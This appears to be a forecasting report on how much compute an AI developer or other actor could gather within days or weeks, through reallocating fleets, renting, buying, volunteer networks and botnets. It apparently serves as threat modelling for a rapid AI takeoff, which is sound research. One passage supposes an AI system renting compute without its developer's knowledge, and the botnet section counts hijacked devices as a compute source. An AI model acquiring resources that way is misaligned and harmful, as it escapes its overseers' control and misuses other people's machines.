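The estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 is fairly solid. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, and Epoch AI converted that power into chips using the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling. A second method, dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, gave 1.64 million.

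Anthropic's figure of 1.19 million is less certain because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI described its competitor to investors. Cloud companies probably use roughly a tenth of that capacity to offer Claude to their own customers. Anthropic pays for those chips but may be unable to reassign them, which would leave about 1.1 million.

Anthropic's spending gives a rough update. It recorded $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) attributes $5.6 billion of that to the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports nearly $10 billion for the third quarter.

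If 1.19 million H100e cost $3.3 billion a quarter, each cost about $2,800 a quarter, and $10 billion would pay for 3.6 million. But Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter for what seems to be only about 300,000 H100e. At $2,800 each, the other $6.25 billion would pay for 2.2 million, for a total of 2.5 million. Anthropic's fleet therefore probably averaged 2.5 to 3.6 million H100e in the third quarter, which is consistent with the fleet quadrupling in a year.

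### Find out what the chips are doing

In 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. Inference was 31% of the total that year and about half by 2025.

By contrast, inference seems to have fallen as a share of Anthropic's spending. Epoch AI puts the company's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development (R&D) and $2.7 billion (40%) for inference. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that customers accounted for less than a third in the first half of 2026. Some of the fall may come from accounting, since the 2025 figures are from press reports and the 2026 figures are from a stock market filing. All these shares of spending match shares of compute only if a company pays about the same price for all its capacity.

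A line labeled "training" in such accounts can mislead, because most R&D compute does not go into the final run that produces a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the other uses: experiments, models the company never releases, and synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for other models to learn from.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives a finer breakdown. Dean's stated best guess was that a leading developer in 2026 would use 40% of its compute for training runs, 20% for synthetic data, 6% for experiments, 4% for running AIs that do research, 28% for customers and 2% for monitoring. The 6% for experiments looks low compared with Denain and Wu's finding, although Dean's "training runs" may include some that they would call experiments.

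### Calculate the largest possible gain

Suppose one research program starts with a share *s* of the fleet and the developer leaves a share *k* with its customers. The program can then grow by at most

**(1 − k) ÷ s**

If customers keep nothing, this is 1/*s*, where *s* is the starting share. The program can't exceed that by moving chips, because it would already have the whole fleet.

The table applies this to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, when customers had about half.

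| Starting share | Program takes everything | Customers keep their half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10× (1.57 million H100e extra) | 5× (0.70 million extra) |
| 25% | 4× (1.31 million extra) | 2× (0.44 million extra) |
| 50% | 2× (0.87 million extra) | 1× (nothing extra) |

If OpenAI's fleet has quadrupled since then, the extra H100e in each cell has quadrupled too, but the multiples are the same.

The starting shares reflect different definitions of the "program." The tenth is Dean's 2026 figure for experiments and research AIs combined. The half covers all of OpenAI's R&D in 2025. The quarter is a rough lower limit for that R&D excluding the final training runs, if those runs took less than half of it.

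The tenfold case is the least realistic for a software-only takeoff. AIs doing research need chips for their experiments as well as for themselves, so taking chips from experiments to run more AIs would hold back the research, a constraint Dean expects to matter. In the forecast, the share of compute for running research AIs stays at 6% throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%. A developer that already directs most of its R&D at improving its AI therefore starts with much closer to half of its compute on that work. If R&D used two thirds of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, cutting off every customer would have multiplied R&D compute by only 1.5.

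The 10× total includes the chips the program already uses, so the program gains nine times its original compute. The total also includes the developer's idle chips, perhaps 5% of its fleet, because they are part of the remainder that the program takes over. Adding them separately would count them twice.

### From training hardware to number of copies

The calculation that gave about 1,250 copies of GPT-4 on its own training cluster gives far more copies of a human-level AI. A well-known older version assumes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same amount of compute to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or some 300 million copies for one year. That would be equivalent to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies had earned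 any money to rent more machines.

Those inputs describe a hypothetical system of the mid-2030s. For current models the inputs have to be guesses, because leading developers rarely disclose how large their models are or how much computation went into them. These are mostly Dean's:

- Training took 4 × 10²⁷ operations over eight months, as Dean forecast for a leading model finished in February 2026. About 650,000 H100e could do this at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed.
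- The model uses 2 trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to produce each token (a word or part of one). This was Dean's guess for a large OpenAI model of 2024.
- Each token takes two operations per parameter, and a copy produces 50 tokens a second.
- The chips are as efficient at inference as they were at training.

One copy then needs 2 × (2 × 10¹²) × 50 = 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would be enough to run 630,000 copies for a year, or about 950,000 for the eight months that training took. This is about 1/500 of the older figure, mainly because the assumed training run is 250 times smaller.

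Memory can change the answer a lot. For every new token, the chips must read the model's parameters and a cache of the text each copy is working on. Dean's method can be applied to a group of 32 H100s, each with 90 gigabytes (GB) of memory readable at 3.6 terabytes (TB) a second. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,000 GB of the group's 2,880 GB. Setting aside 280 GB for other needs leaves 1,600 GB for caches. If a copy working with 20,000 tokens of text needs 10 GB, a figure scaled down from Dean's for a larger model, 160 copies fit. To produce one token for every copy, the group must read 2.6 TB of parameters and caches. It can read 115 TB a second, so each copy gets about 44 tokens a second.

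If the whole training cluster consisted of such groups, it could run about 3.2 million copies. That would require 44% of the chips' peak 8-bit speed, which is more than most developers seem to achieve. An AI doing research may also need far more text in its context. With 200,000 tokens per copy, only 16 copies fit in each group, and the cluster runs about 320,000. A reasonable estimate for a model of this size is therefore 300,000 to 3 million copies.

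The number of copies also depends on how fast each one has to run. Dean calculated that 1,000 specialized chips that a developer might have in 2027 could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The faster copies would produce about a fifteenth as much text in total.

A training cluster may be able to run many copies of the AI system, but it isn't an additional source of compute because it is already part of the developer's fleet. It also won't be idle after a training run if the next run is waiting for it. But Epoch AI observes that developers' available compute has grown relative to the size of their training runs, so a count of copies based on one run may be well below what the whole fleet could support.

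### How fast the chips can change jobs

Switching a server from one model to another is routine. DeepSeek moves spare inference servers to research every night, which shows that a developer can do it within hours. Chips that serve customers already run large models, so they could run copies of a new one of similar size with little preparation. A reasonable guess is that within a day a developer could switch 50% to 90% of the chips it had decided to release, and within a week nearly all of them.

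Using those chips to train one large model would be harder. Dean noted that OpenAI rented from at least three companies in 2024, and doubted that the links between their data centers were good enough for a training run on many more chips than the about 100,000 H100s in OpenAI's main cluster. Chips scattered across many sites can run separate copies or small experiments, but a large training run might need weeks of preparation or might not be practical.

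Mixed hardware causes another delay. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably drew about half of the power in Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, with Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs drawing the rest. A program written for one type usually needs changes before it runs well on another. Anthropic has software that assigns work across all three types, but Forlini reports that it took "years of significant investment to build". If a developer lacks such software, its system might be able to use only some of its chips in the first week.

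### When the parent company owns the chips

Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, of which Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million. Epoch AI's central figures roughly break down the other 1.8 million. Google's cloud business had half of the running total, and about 1.1 million of that half was used for purposes other than DeepMind's models, mainly serving outside customers. The remaining 0.7 million ran Google's other products, such as search and advertising.

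DeepMind can't take any of these chips on its own authority. If Google's management gave it all the compute Google uses internally, DeepMind would have 2.3 million H100e, or about 1.5 times as much as before. Getting more would require taking chips from cloud customers, including Anthropic. These figures are uncertain because DeepMind's share of the running total could be from a third to two thirds.

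Meta's AI lab could have gained slightly more in relative terms. Meta was using about 0.8 million H100e for other purposes, so the lab's compute could have grown from 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e. But those chips support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year, or about $550 million a day.

A parent company can also shrink its lab's fleet by renting out chips. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026, after SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX then agreed to rent Google another 110,000 GPUs from October, probably about 280,000 H100e. That would leave SpaceXAI with about 0.8 million H100e unless new construction made up the difference.

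### What it costs to turn customers away

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. Shutting out every customer would therefore have cost it nearly $900 million in a week or $3.9 billion in a month. It would have saved almost nothing on compute, because Anthropic is committed to long contracts with its suppliers. Some of the revenue might not have come back when service resumed, because customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

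A partial diversion would be much cheaper than these averages suggest. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and it could restrict free users first. A developer could also slow down responses or lower usage limits. For a day or a week, it would probably take chips from other R&D and free users first, and from large business customers last.

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than $5.40. On average, Anthropic would have been better off paying five times its usual price for extra chips than taking them from paying customers, if any were available to rent.

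## Estimate what can be rented within days or weeks

At the end of 2026, a well-known company with plenty of money could probably rent about 25,000 H100e within a day, 100,000 within a week and 200,000 within a month. These figures could be wrong by a factor of four to ten in either direction, because cloud companies rarely disclose how many chips they have free.

### The ways to rent

The simplest way to rent compute is on demand. The customer starts a machine, pays by the hour and shuts it down when the work is done. Spot capacity costs less, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice, often because a customer paying full price wants it. Reserved capacity comes with a contract for a fixed term. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines from many owners, some of whom offer very few.

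Providers sell most AI compute on long contracts. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) explains why this is especially true of neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialize in GPUs. The contracts are usually "take-or-pay", so the customer pays the agreed price whether or not it uses the chips. GPUs lose value too fast to secure a loan, so lenders rely on the contracts instead, and a young neocloud may have to find customers before it can borrow the money to buy chips. A customer without a long contract can rent only the chips that the provider couldn't sell that way or has held back.

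Spot machines can be rented quickly, but Amazon can reclaim one with two minutes' warning. It publishes how often it reclaims each type of machine, but only in bands that run from under 5% to over 20% a month. At 20% a month, a buyer with 1,000 spot machines would lose about 50 in the first week. The published rates reflect ordinary demand, when no single customer is trying to rent everything, and they exclude requests that failed because no machine was free.

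### Prices without quantities

A buyer can't tell from a listed price how many chips are available at that price. On December 3, 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, a page that tracks rental offers, had 82 live listings. The lowest price per gigabyte of memory was for an AMD MI300X, a rival to the H100, at $0.50 an hour. At that rate, $10 million would rent 119,000 of them for a week, but the offer was for only one. The whole page would amount to 656 GPUs if each listing stood for one eight-GPU server, or 65,600 if each stood for a hundred such servers.

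Price surveys have the same weakness. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, based on only 36 listings from 34 providers. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, but EconoTimes cautions that the two are not directly comparable. The index gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so large customers' discounts may explain some of the gap.

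Accounts from people who trade in bulk are more informative about depth, though they are mostly anecdotes. In June, Burch and Margulies reported that brokers saw demand exceeding supply by 50 to 1. That ratio is probably too high, because a customer who asks ten brokers for the same chips may be counted ten times. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". An estimate of rentable compute can therefore go out of date within a few months.

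### What chips cost to rent in 2026

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | about $2.00 | | |
| Early August | $2.69 | | |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| October 16 | $2.74 | | |
| November 24 | | $6.53 | |
| November 28 | $2.95 | $6.88 | $9.52 |

Rents rose for most of the year, even for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. H100 rents rose 22% between August and September, according to figures from Ornn, a trading platform for compute. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, links this rise to a shortage of newer chips, which sent buyers back to older ones.

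The rows come from more than one index, and their prices are not quite consistent. The October price was 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier, which implies about $2.62 in mid-September. Nine days before that, Ornn had reported an H100 price of $3.28. Either the price fell by a fifth in nine days or the two indexes cover different rentals, so a single quoted price for an H100 is probably accurate to within about 20%.

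In the last week of November, investors saw some evidence of a chip glut they had feared for months. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, describes a client note from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and its data centers, had reportedly cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Ornn's prices were also below their autumn peaks, by 24% for the B300, 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports two reasons to expect more supply. New US rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which may free those chips for American customers, and JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

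But most rents rose again that same week. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H200's weekly gain at 14.7%, and on November 28 renting an H200 cost 51% more than in early September, and renting a B200 cost 41% more. Rents would probably not have stayed so high if hundreds of thousands of chips had been idle. The November reports are better evidence of a slight cooling in the market than of a large surplus.

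The choice of chip also affects how much compute a budget can rent. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it rented for 2.3 times as much. Customers evidently pay for its larger memory, which H100e doesn't measure. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so at $9.52 it cost about $3.80 per H100e.

### The budget test

The number of chips a budget can rent is

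**budget ÷ (hourly price × hours)**

At $3 an hour, an H100 costs $72 a day, $504 a week and $2,160 for 30 days.

| Budget | For one day | For one week | For 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 139,000 | 20,000 | 4,600 |
| $100 million | 1.4 million | 200,000 | 46,000 |
| $1 billion | 14 million | 2 million | 460,000 |

By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped about 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China. At $3 per chip-hour, a billion dollars would in theory rent half of them for a week. For a one-day rental, it would cover more than three times as many chips as Nvidia had shipped. Even the smaller estimates assume that owners have that many chips free and that the price stays at $3 while one customer rents them all.

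### How Anthropic rented Colossus 1

The lease of Colossus 1 is the best-documented case of a very large rental at short notice. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 and urgently needed more compute when it grew much faster. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

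SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it was training its next model at a newer data center, Colossus 2, and its engineers had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that they ran into delays when linking the site to two campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had aging network equipment and several generations of chips. Such problems matter less to a tenant answering customers' requests, because each copy of a model can run on a small group of chips.

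On May 6, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it expected access to more than 220,000 GPUs "within the month". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) assumes that Anthropic was using them by June 1, 26 days later. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, describes the capacity as growing through May and June at a reduced fee, so some chips may have taken up to eight weeks. Both periods would be longer if they included the negotiations before May 6.

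Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100e, a little below the usual round figure of 300,000. The site has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. SpaceX's AI company took 15 months from the start of construction to reach that capacity. Changing the tenant took only weeks because the power, cooling and network were already working.

The agreed rent was $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at the two Colossus sites. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 of them, which leaves about 95,000 at Colossus 2. If those 95,000 are Blackwells, they add about 240,000 H100e, bringing the lease to roughly 515,000 H100e at $3.30 an hour each. That would raise the lower estimate of Anthropic's fleet in the third quarter from 2.5 million to about 2.7 million H100e, because it assumed that the same money paid for only 300,000 H100e.

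Either side could end the original lease with 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, Anthropic had agreed to rent much more, for about $3.1 billion a month from December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that neither side can now give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March under the other. SpaceX has a similar lease with Google, under which capacity arrived gradually through September, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Chips leased with a 90-day notice period can't return to the market within a month unless both sides agree.

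### The 50,000 H200s

According to the SemiAnalysis note, Anthropic will not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX has been offering the chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's market price of $6.53. They may well be the H200s at Colossus 1, since the numbers match.

自由時報 notes that neither company had confirmed this and that Anthropic's reasons were unclear. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, disputes that demand is falling. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity, and that Google also wanted more. The same report says Anthropic executives had told analysts that the agreement would not continue past the middle of 2027. Both sides have a financial interest in what they say, since Musk has chips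 to rent out and Anthropic has a price to negotiate.

At $5 per H100e-hour, the whole cluster would cost $42 million a week. A buyer who started looking in early December would probably get none of it within a month, because SpaceX is offering it for the new year. When a new tenant takes over the chips, Anthropic will lose the same 50,000 H100e.

The offer also gives some evidence of how much capacity the market can absorb. In June, SpaceX told US regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to say so because it was arguing that its business didn't depend on Anthropic. A 23% discount on part of that capacity, offered weeks or months ahead, suggests that finding new tenants takes some effort. It could also mean that everyone expects lower rents in 2027, when many more chips arrive.

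### What slows a buyer down

Copying a 1,000 GB model onto rented machines takes less than 15 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Getting permission to use the machines usually takes longer. Large cloud companies limit how many GPUs each account can start, and for the most powerful chips a new account's limit is often zero until the provider approves an increase. Providers also check customers' identity and means of payment, and the new US rules on Chinese companies give them another reason to find out who is behind a large order.

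A buyer's credit matters more as the order grows. Burch and Margulies write that leading neoclouds such as Nebius would turn most buyers away because they save their chips for larger, more creditworthy customers. Other buyers pay more at smaller providers. A rich but unknown buyer could remove the credit risk by paying in advance, but providers might still serve regular customers first.

A minimum rental term can sharply reduce the number of chips a budget covers. At $3 an hour, one H100 costs about $500 for a week and $26,000 for a year. A budget of $100 million therefore covers about 200,000 H100s for a week, but only 3,800 if the seller requires a one-year take-or-pay contract. A buyer that needs the chips for one week would also pay for the other 51, unless it can sublet them.

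Large orders also take time to assemble. Burch and Margulies say that AI labs have no interest in combining hundreds of small deployments, and that large neoclouds sometimes resell the capacity of small ones. A buyer in a hurry might have to combine small deployments itself, with a separate account and contract at each provider.

An AI system acting without its developer's knowledge would face the same checks without a company's backing, so it could presumably rent far less compute than a known customer could in the same time.

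### How much is there to rent?

No one publishes how much compute can be rented at short notice, so it has to be estimated from the total. At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers were running about 5.9 million H100e beyond what the five leading developers used. Google and Meta used about 1.5 million of that for their own products, which leaves 4.4 million, most of it probably in the clouds of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. If that amount slightly more than doubles during 2026, like other compute outside OpenAI and Anthropic, it will be close to 10 million by the end of the year. Including smaller cloud companies would raise this figure, and subtracting Microsoft's and Amazon's own use would lower it.

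Perhaps 10% of a cloud company's chips are idle, including reserves and chips whose tenants aren't using them. If half of the idle chips are for rent, about 500,000 H100e are available. One buyer might have 5% of these running within a day, 20% within a week and 40% within a month. These percentages are guesses. The buyer could use its existing accounts up to their limits within a day, get approvals and talk to sales staff within a week, and sign some contracts within a month.

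| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| For rent at short notice (H100e) | 250,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| Running within a day | 2,500 (1%) | 25,000 (5%) | 150,000 (10%) |
| Running within a week | 12,500 (5%) | 100,000 (20%) | 600,000 (40%) |
| Running within a month | 50,000 (20%) | 200,000 (40%) | 1.05 million (70%) |

The low column assumes that 5% of cloud companies' chips are idle, and the high column assumes 30%. Both again assume that half of the idle chips are for rent. An unknown buyer with new accounts could rent close to the low estimate, while a frontier developer could rent close to the high one during a real glut. None of the figures excludes chips that are too scattered or have too little memory for the task.

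The Colossus 1 lease alone transferred 276,000 H100e in four to eight weeks, so leasing a similar site would more than double the middle estimate for a month. But the site's owner would have to want a tenant at the right time. SpaceX did partly because it was having trouble using its own compute.

The middle column also shows when supply, rather than money, becomes the limit. Renting 25,000 H100e for a day costs $1.8 million at $3 an hour each. Renting 100,000 for a week costs $50 million, or about $64 million at the B200's price per H100e. A buyer with $10 million to spend in a week is limited by money and gets about 20,000 H100s. A buyer with $100 million could pay for 200,000 but would find perhaps half that many, and the remaining money would go unspent or push up the price.

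### Bidding for chips that others are using

A buyer who offers more than the going rate can also get chips that other customers are using. Spot customers lose theirs first, within minutes. In Alibaba's fleet, stopping interruptible jobs would have freed about a quarter of the GPUs, while only 7% were unreserved. American cloud companies don't publish comparable figures, and their spot capacity probably shrinks when demand is strong. On-demand customers normally keep their machines until they stop them, but may find none available when they return. Reserved customers keep theirs until their contracts end, although some might sublet at a high enough price.

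A frontier developer could outbid most of these customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than five times its spending on compute for customers, so on average it could have paid $15 an hour for a chip that usually costs $3. Few startups or university groups could match that for long. High rents can also lead owners to set aside their own projects. *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, while Musk sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

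Bidding changes who has the chips but does not add any to the world's total. It can speed up one developer's research a great deal, but if two developers try it, they will mostly raise each other's costs.

### Buying chips instead

Buying is too slow for all three deadlines, except perhaps for a company that already has empty, powered space. In June 2026, a buyer could order Nvidia B300 servers with a down payment of 10% to 20% and wait 8 to 16 weeks for delivery, according to Burch and Margulies. The unsold servers that The Information reported in November might arrive sooner. Used chips were even harder to find than new ones, because owners could earn more by renting them out than by selling.

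The servers then need a building with power and cooling. Burch and Margulies found that nearly every site leasing such space in the United States and Canada was fully booked, and utilities were quoting four to seven years for a new grid connection. Makers of gas turbines, which some data centers use to generate their own power, were quoting three to four years. According to SpaceX's filing, bringing the first cluster online took 122 days at Colossus 1, which is in a former factory, and 91 days at Colossus 2, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data center.

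Buying also provides much less compute at first than renting for the same money. At $37,000 each, $100 million buys about 2,700 B200s, or 6,800 H100e, before any spending on servers, buildings or electricity. A $25,000 H100 costs as much as renting one for 50 weeks at $3 an hour, so owning would become cheaper only after roughly a year of heavy use.

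## Estimate what consumer devices and botnets could supply

An actor that can't rent enough data center chips might turn to home computers. The game store Steam reported about 132 million monthly users in 2021. If 100 million PCs like theirs each had a GPU capable of 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, they could in theory supply about 5 million H100e, an eighth of the AI chip capacity that may be running at the end of 2026. Owners would have to lend these machines, or someone would have to hijack them, and past cases of both suggest how much one actor could get.

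### The Folding@home surge of 2020

Folding@home is a research project in which volunteers let their computers simulate how proteins move. It had about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic. At the end of February 2020 it began working on the coronavirus, and in March its director, Greg Bowman, said 400,000 people had joined in two weeks. About a month after that work began, the project announced it had passed one exaFLOPS, which is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. By mid-April it claimed 2.4 exaFLOPS, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

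The project claimed the larger figure partly because it converted the GPUs' work into the greater number of operations that an ordinary processor would need for the same job. The project's scientists later published a more conservative peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores.

Dividing 1.01 exaFLOPS by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second gives only 510 H100e. This is a mistake, because Folding@home counted 32-bit operations and the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones, which chips can do much faster. It is better to start from the devices. Gaming GPUs of the time ranged from under 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second to a little over 200 trillion. With an average of 50 trillion, which is a guess, the GPUs come to

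280,000 × 50 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 7,100 H100e.

The processor cores add several hundred more. As a check, 1.01 exaFLOPS equals about 15,000 H100s doing ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at about 67 trillion operations a second each. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, which is tolerable given how mixed the hardware was. The same number of today's mid-range cards would equal about 14,000 H100e.

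This is probably close to the most compute that volunteers could donate in a month. The cause was unusually popular, many people were stuck at home, and the project already had working software and 20 years of experience. Even so, its servers ran short of jobs to hand out in March, and many of the new machines had to wait.

### The GPUs that Ethereum left behind

Paying people to run computations attracted far more GPUs than asking for volunteers did. Until September 15, 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum paid people to run the calculations that secured it, which is called mining. That day it switched to a method that needs almost no computing, and all of its miners lost that income at once.

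Just before the switch, the network performed about 900 trillion hashes a second, which are the calculations that miners race to complete. A typical mining GPU managed about 60 million a second, which implies 15 million GPUs. If specialized mining machines did a fifth of the work, the estimate falls to about 12 million GPUs. Many were older cards without fast 8-bit arithmetic, so 50 trillion operations a second per card is again a reasonable average. Together, the GPUs would equal roughly 300,000 H100e, slightly more than Colossus 1.

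Within days, some of the miners moved to Ethereum Classic, a smaller network that still paid for the same calculations. Its mining power rose from about 60 trillion hashes a second to about 300 trillion, an increase equal to roughly a quarter of Ethereum's mining power. But the same rewards were now split among many more machines, and about half of the added power soon left. Other miners turned their cards off or sold them to gamers.

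About 300,000 H100e became available in one day to anyone willing to pay, but very few of the cards went to AI. HIVE, one of the larger mining companies to try AI work, had about 38,000 GPUs, or 0.3% of the 12 million, and only ever used part of that fleet for it. CoreWeave also started as an Ethereum miner, but it had begun moving into cloud computing years before the switch, and it built its AI business mainly on new data center GPUs. Most mining cards had too little memory for large models, and miners had connected them in ways that suited little besides mining. Demand for AI chips was much weaker in 2022 than it is now, so AI companies might use more of a similar surplus today. No such surplus exists, however, because no other cryptocurrency has used GPUs on that scale since.

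### Machines online, machines infected and addresses seen

Devices in a botnet, a network that someone controls without the device owners' permission, are harder to count. Published botnet sizes may refer to the devices online at one time, all devices ever infected, or the internet addresses from which investigators saw traffic. Only the devices online at the same time can supply compute at a given moment, and their number is usually the smallest of the three.

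Sality, a botnet of PCs that began in 2003, is an extreme case. Europol counted over one million infected machines at the peak and more than 11 million addresses over two decades (Muncaster, 2026, *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*). The peak figure is clearly rounded, since *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives it as "as many as one million". When US and European authorities disrupted Sality on August 31, 2026, just over 15,000 machines were still connected (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). The address count is more than 700 times that number.

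Counts of addresses are easily mistaken for counts of devices. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that Sality infected more than 11 million devices, but Europol was counting addresses.

Addresses outnumber devices because internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. Researchers who studied the Torpig botnet found 1.2 million addresses but only about 180,000 machines when they used each machine's own identifier, eWeek reports. Lanstein (2010), in *NSP-SEC*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, reports about ten addresses per machine over a week in several other large botnets. Lanstein also points out that the "13 million systems" widely attributed to the Mariposa botnet were addresses collected over more than a month. The longer addresses are counted, the more the total overstates the number of machines. Address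 counts can also miss devices, because several in one home can share an address, but this error was much smaller in these cases.

Some of the exaggeration may be deliberate. Giles Hogben, who edited a report on botnets, said in eWeek that estimates often come without any explanation of the method. He also found that organizations are more likely to get funding when the threat appears larger, which gives them a reason to publicize large numbers.

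### How large recent botnets were

The largest recent botnets consist mostly of cheap household electronics. The best measured is Kimwolf, which runs mainly on Android TV boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that the Chinese security research group took control of one of the botnet's internet domains and counted the devices that contacted it. The group saw 1.36 million addresses on December 3, 2025, 1.83 million the next day and 1.5 million the day after, but 2.7 million different addresses over the three days. Its full count reached 3.66 million.

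XLab concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices, because its researchers had seen only part of the network and not every TV box is on at the same time. The 1.8 million figure is a more believable device count than 3.66 million because it covers a single day, which leaves little time for addresses to change. Far fewer devices may have been usable at any moment. A cloud company counted 450,000 participating addresses in one November attack, although the operators may have held some devices back. The daily count fell to about 200,000 after others shut down parts of Kimwolf's infrastructure.

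The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts Kimwolf, Aisuru and two smaller botnets at over three million devices in total as of March 2026. Most were video recorders, cameras and routers. Adding up separate estimates for each botnet would count many devices twice, because XLab found Kimwolf and Aisuru on many of the same devices. XLab believes that one group ran both.

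In the autumn of 2026, Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) estimates that the operation also cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices. Those devices belonged to the networks of several XCPE customers, who had also reached devices by other routes, so no single botnet contained all 11.3 million. The 1.3 million figure may be too low. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient helped with the operation, calls it "highly conservative" in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026).

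BadBox 2.0 was larger still, with over 10 million uncertified Android devices compromised, according to Google. But when defenders interrupted its communications in early 2025, they cut off about 500,000 devices, according to Red Hot Cyber. The botnet may have grown afterward, some devices may have been off, or the defenders may have been unable to reach parts of the network.

State-backed groups have built smaller botnets. The network company Lumen found that Raptor Train, which it attributes to Chinese hackers, had over 60,000 active devices at its peak in June 2023. In all, the botnet had included more than 200,000 devices.

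| Botnet | Active together | Infected in total | Addresses seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality (PCs) | about 1 million at peak, 15,000 in August 2026 | not known | over 11 million |
| Torpig (PCs) | not known | 180,000 in ten days | 1.2 million |
| Kimwolf (TV boxes) | not known | over 1.8 million | 3.66 million |
| XCPE (TV boxes) | not known | over 1.3 million | not known |
| BadBox 2.0 (Android devices) | not known | over 10 million | not known |
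| Raptor Train (routers, cameras) | 60,000 at peak | over 200,000 | not known |

### Convert devices to H100e

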